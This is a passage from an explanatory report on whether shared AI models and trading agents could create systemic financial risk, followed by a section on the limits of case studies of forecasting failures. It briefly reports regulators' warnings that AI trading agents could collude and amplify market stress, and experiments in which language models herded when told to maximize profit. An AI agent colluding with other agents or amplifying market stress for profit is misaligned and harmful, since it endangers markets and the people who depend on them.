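The Bank of England has warned about harm from shared AI models but has not reported any so far. Jonathan Hall, a member of its Financial Policy Committee, told Parliament in October 2025 that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets at that point, according to Commons in *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*. In April 2026 the committee reached a similar conclusion about AI agents, programs that can carry out a series of actions on their own. It added that the risk could grow quickly, Bruce (2026) reports in *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System*.

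According to the Bank of England's July 2026 *Financial Stability Report*, trading firms used systems with more autonomy mainly for research, coding support and surveillance, and seldom let them trade by themselves. One obstacle is that firms find it hard to check such systems in markets where economic relationships can change quickly.

The warnings have nevertheless become more specific. In November 2026, Hall said that trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of liquidity (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*). That month, the committee still considered the use of agents in systemically important functions limited, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026). The article also reports results from an October survey by the Bank and another regulator, the Financial Conduct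 Authority. Among firms that answered the full survey, 80% used agents to support human decisions, 46% had agents that could act within set limits, and only 2% had agents with broad autonomy.

Firms behaving alike have harmed markets, but the Bank of England doesn't trace that to AI. Its July report found that hedge funds amplified the moves in UK government bond yields after war broke out in the Middle East in early 2026, by selling holdings they had bought with borrowed money. The November edition of its *Financial Stability Report* (2026) cited market intelligence that pointed to similar selling as one cause of a rise in French yields. A relatively small number of funds follow similar strategies in several countries' bonds. These episodes show that firms acting alike can amplify market moves, and that they can crowd into the same positions without sharing a model.

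Simulations might reveal the danger before it appears in a market. In *Project Logos* (2026), the Bank for International Settlements (which serves central banks), the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank put language models in charge of portfolios in an artificial market and compare their decisions with those of managers who follow fixed rules. They aim to find out which conditions make the decisions more or less alike. The project began in June 2026, and no results seem to have appeared yet.

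Laboratory experiments on herding have been mildly reassuring. When language models replaced the human participants in a classic investment game, they followed their own information more often than people did and copied others less. However, they did herd when the experimenters told them to maximize profit and herding was the profitable choice.

But trades can also be correlated without copying. In such a game, each player receives separate information, so players who ignore each other make more varied decisions. In a real market, firms whose agents run on the same language model could read the same news and reach the same conclusion without looking at each other. The results on panels of language models make this plausible, since different models often choose the same wrong answer, and repeated answers from one model are even more alike. A test of the Bank's concern would have to give the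 agents the same news and measure how similar their mistakes are.

If shared errors did cause a crash, each firm's uncertainty estimates would probably not stop it. In the speech *Agents of change*, Breeden (2026), the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, therefore discusses safeguards outside the models, including a possible switch to limit or stop trading across a whole market if faulty models cause a collapse.

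### What a case can establish

All these accounts lack a proper comparison group. Measuring what Zillow's overconfidence cost would require a company with the same managers and houses but an accurate estimate of its own uncertainty. Opendoor is the nearest substitute, but it differed in many other ways. The Forecast Hub comes closest to a controlled test, because many teams predicted the same outcomes alongside a simple baseline. That design can show which forecasts were better, but not what officials would have done with them.

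Failures also attract more attention than successes, so a common feature of forecasting can be mistaken for the cause of a failure. Suppose 100 companies rely on combined forecasts and 80 of them are overconfident. Ten companies fail, eight of them overconfident. A writer who studies only the failures will find overconfidence in 80% of them and may blame it. But 72 of the 90 survivors, also 80%, were overconfident, so in this example overconfidence made no difference to a company's chance of failing. Such a situation is possible, since almost every team's intervals in the Hub's records were too narrow, including those of the best teams.

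Underconfidence is even easier to miss than overconfidence. A bank that overstates its borrowers' risk turns away good customers, and an underconfident hospital system sends patients to specialists they don't need. Neither error produces a dramatic loss or a public inquiry, so a collection of well-known cases will contain many overconfident models and few underconfident ones, even if both kinds of error are common and costly.

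The people who wrote these documents have a stake in how events are explained. A chief executive who blames unpredictable prices draws attention away from the decision to buy so many houses, and a rating agency can describe a fall in house prices as unforeseeable. CDC staff and many of the forecasters co-wrote the public evaluation of the Hub's case forecasts, although they reported their own failures in detail.

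The Hub's evidence is still much stronger than Zillow's, because the teams filed every forecast, with its interval, before the outcome was known. Anyone could check the good forecasts as well as the bad ones. Companies rarely publish such a record, but a lender or a hospital could keep one internally. It would have to include each stated probability, the decision that followed and the outcome, even when nothing went wrong.
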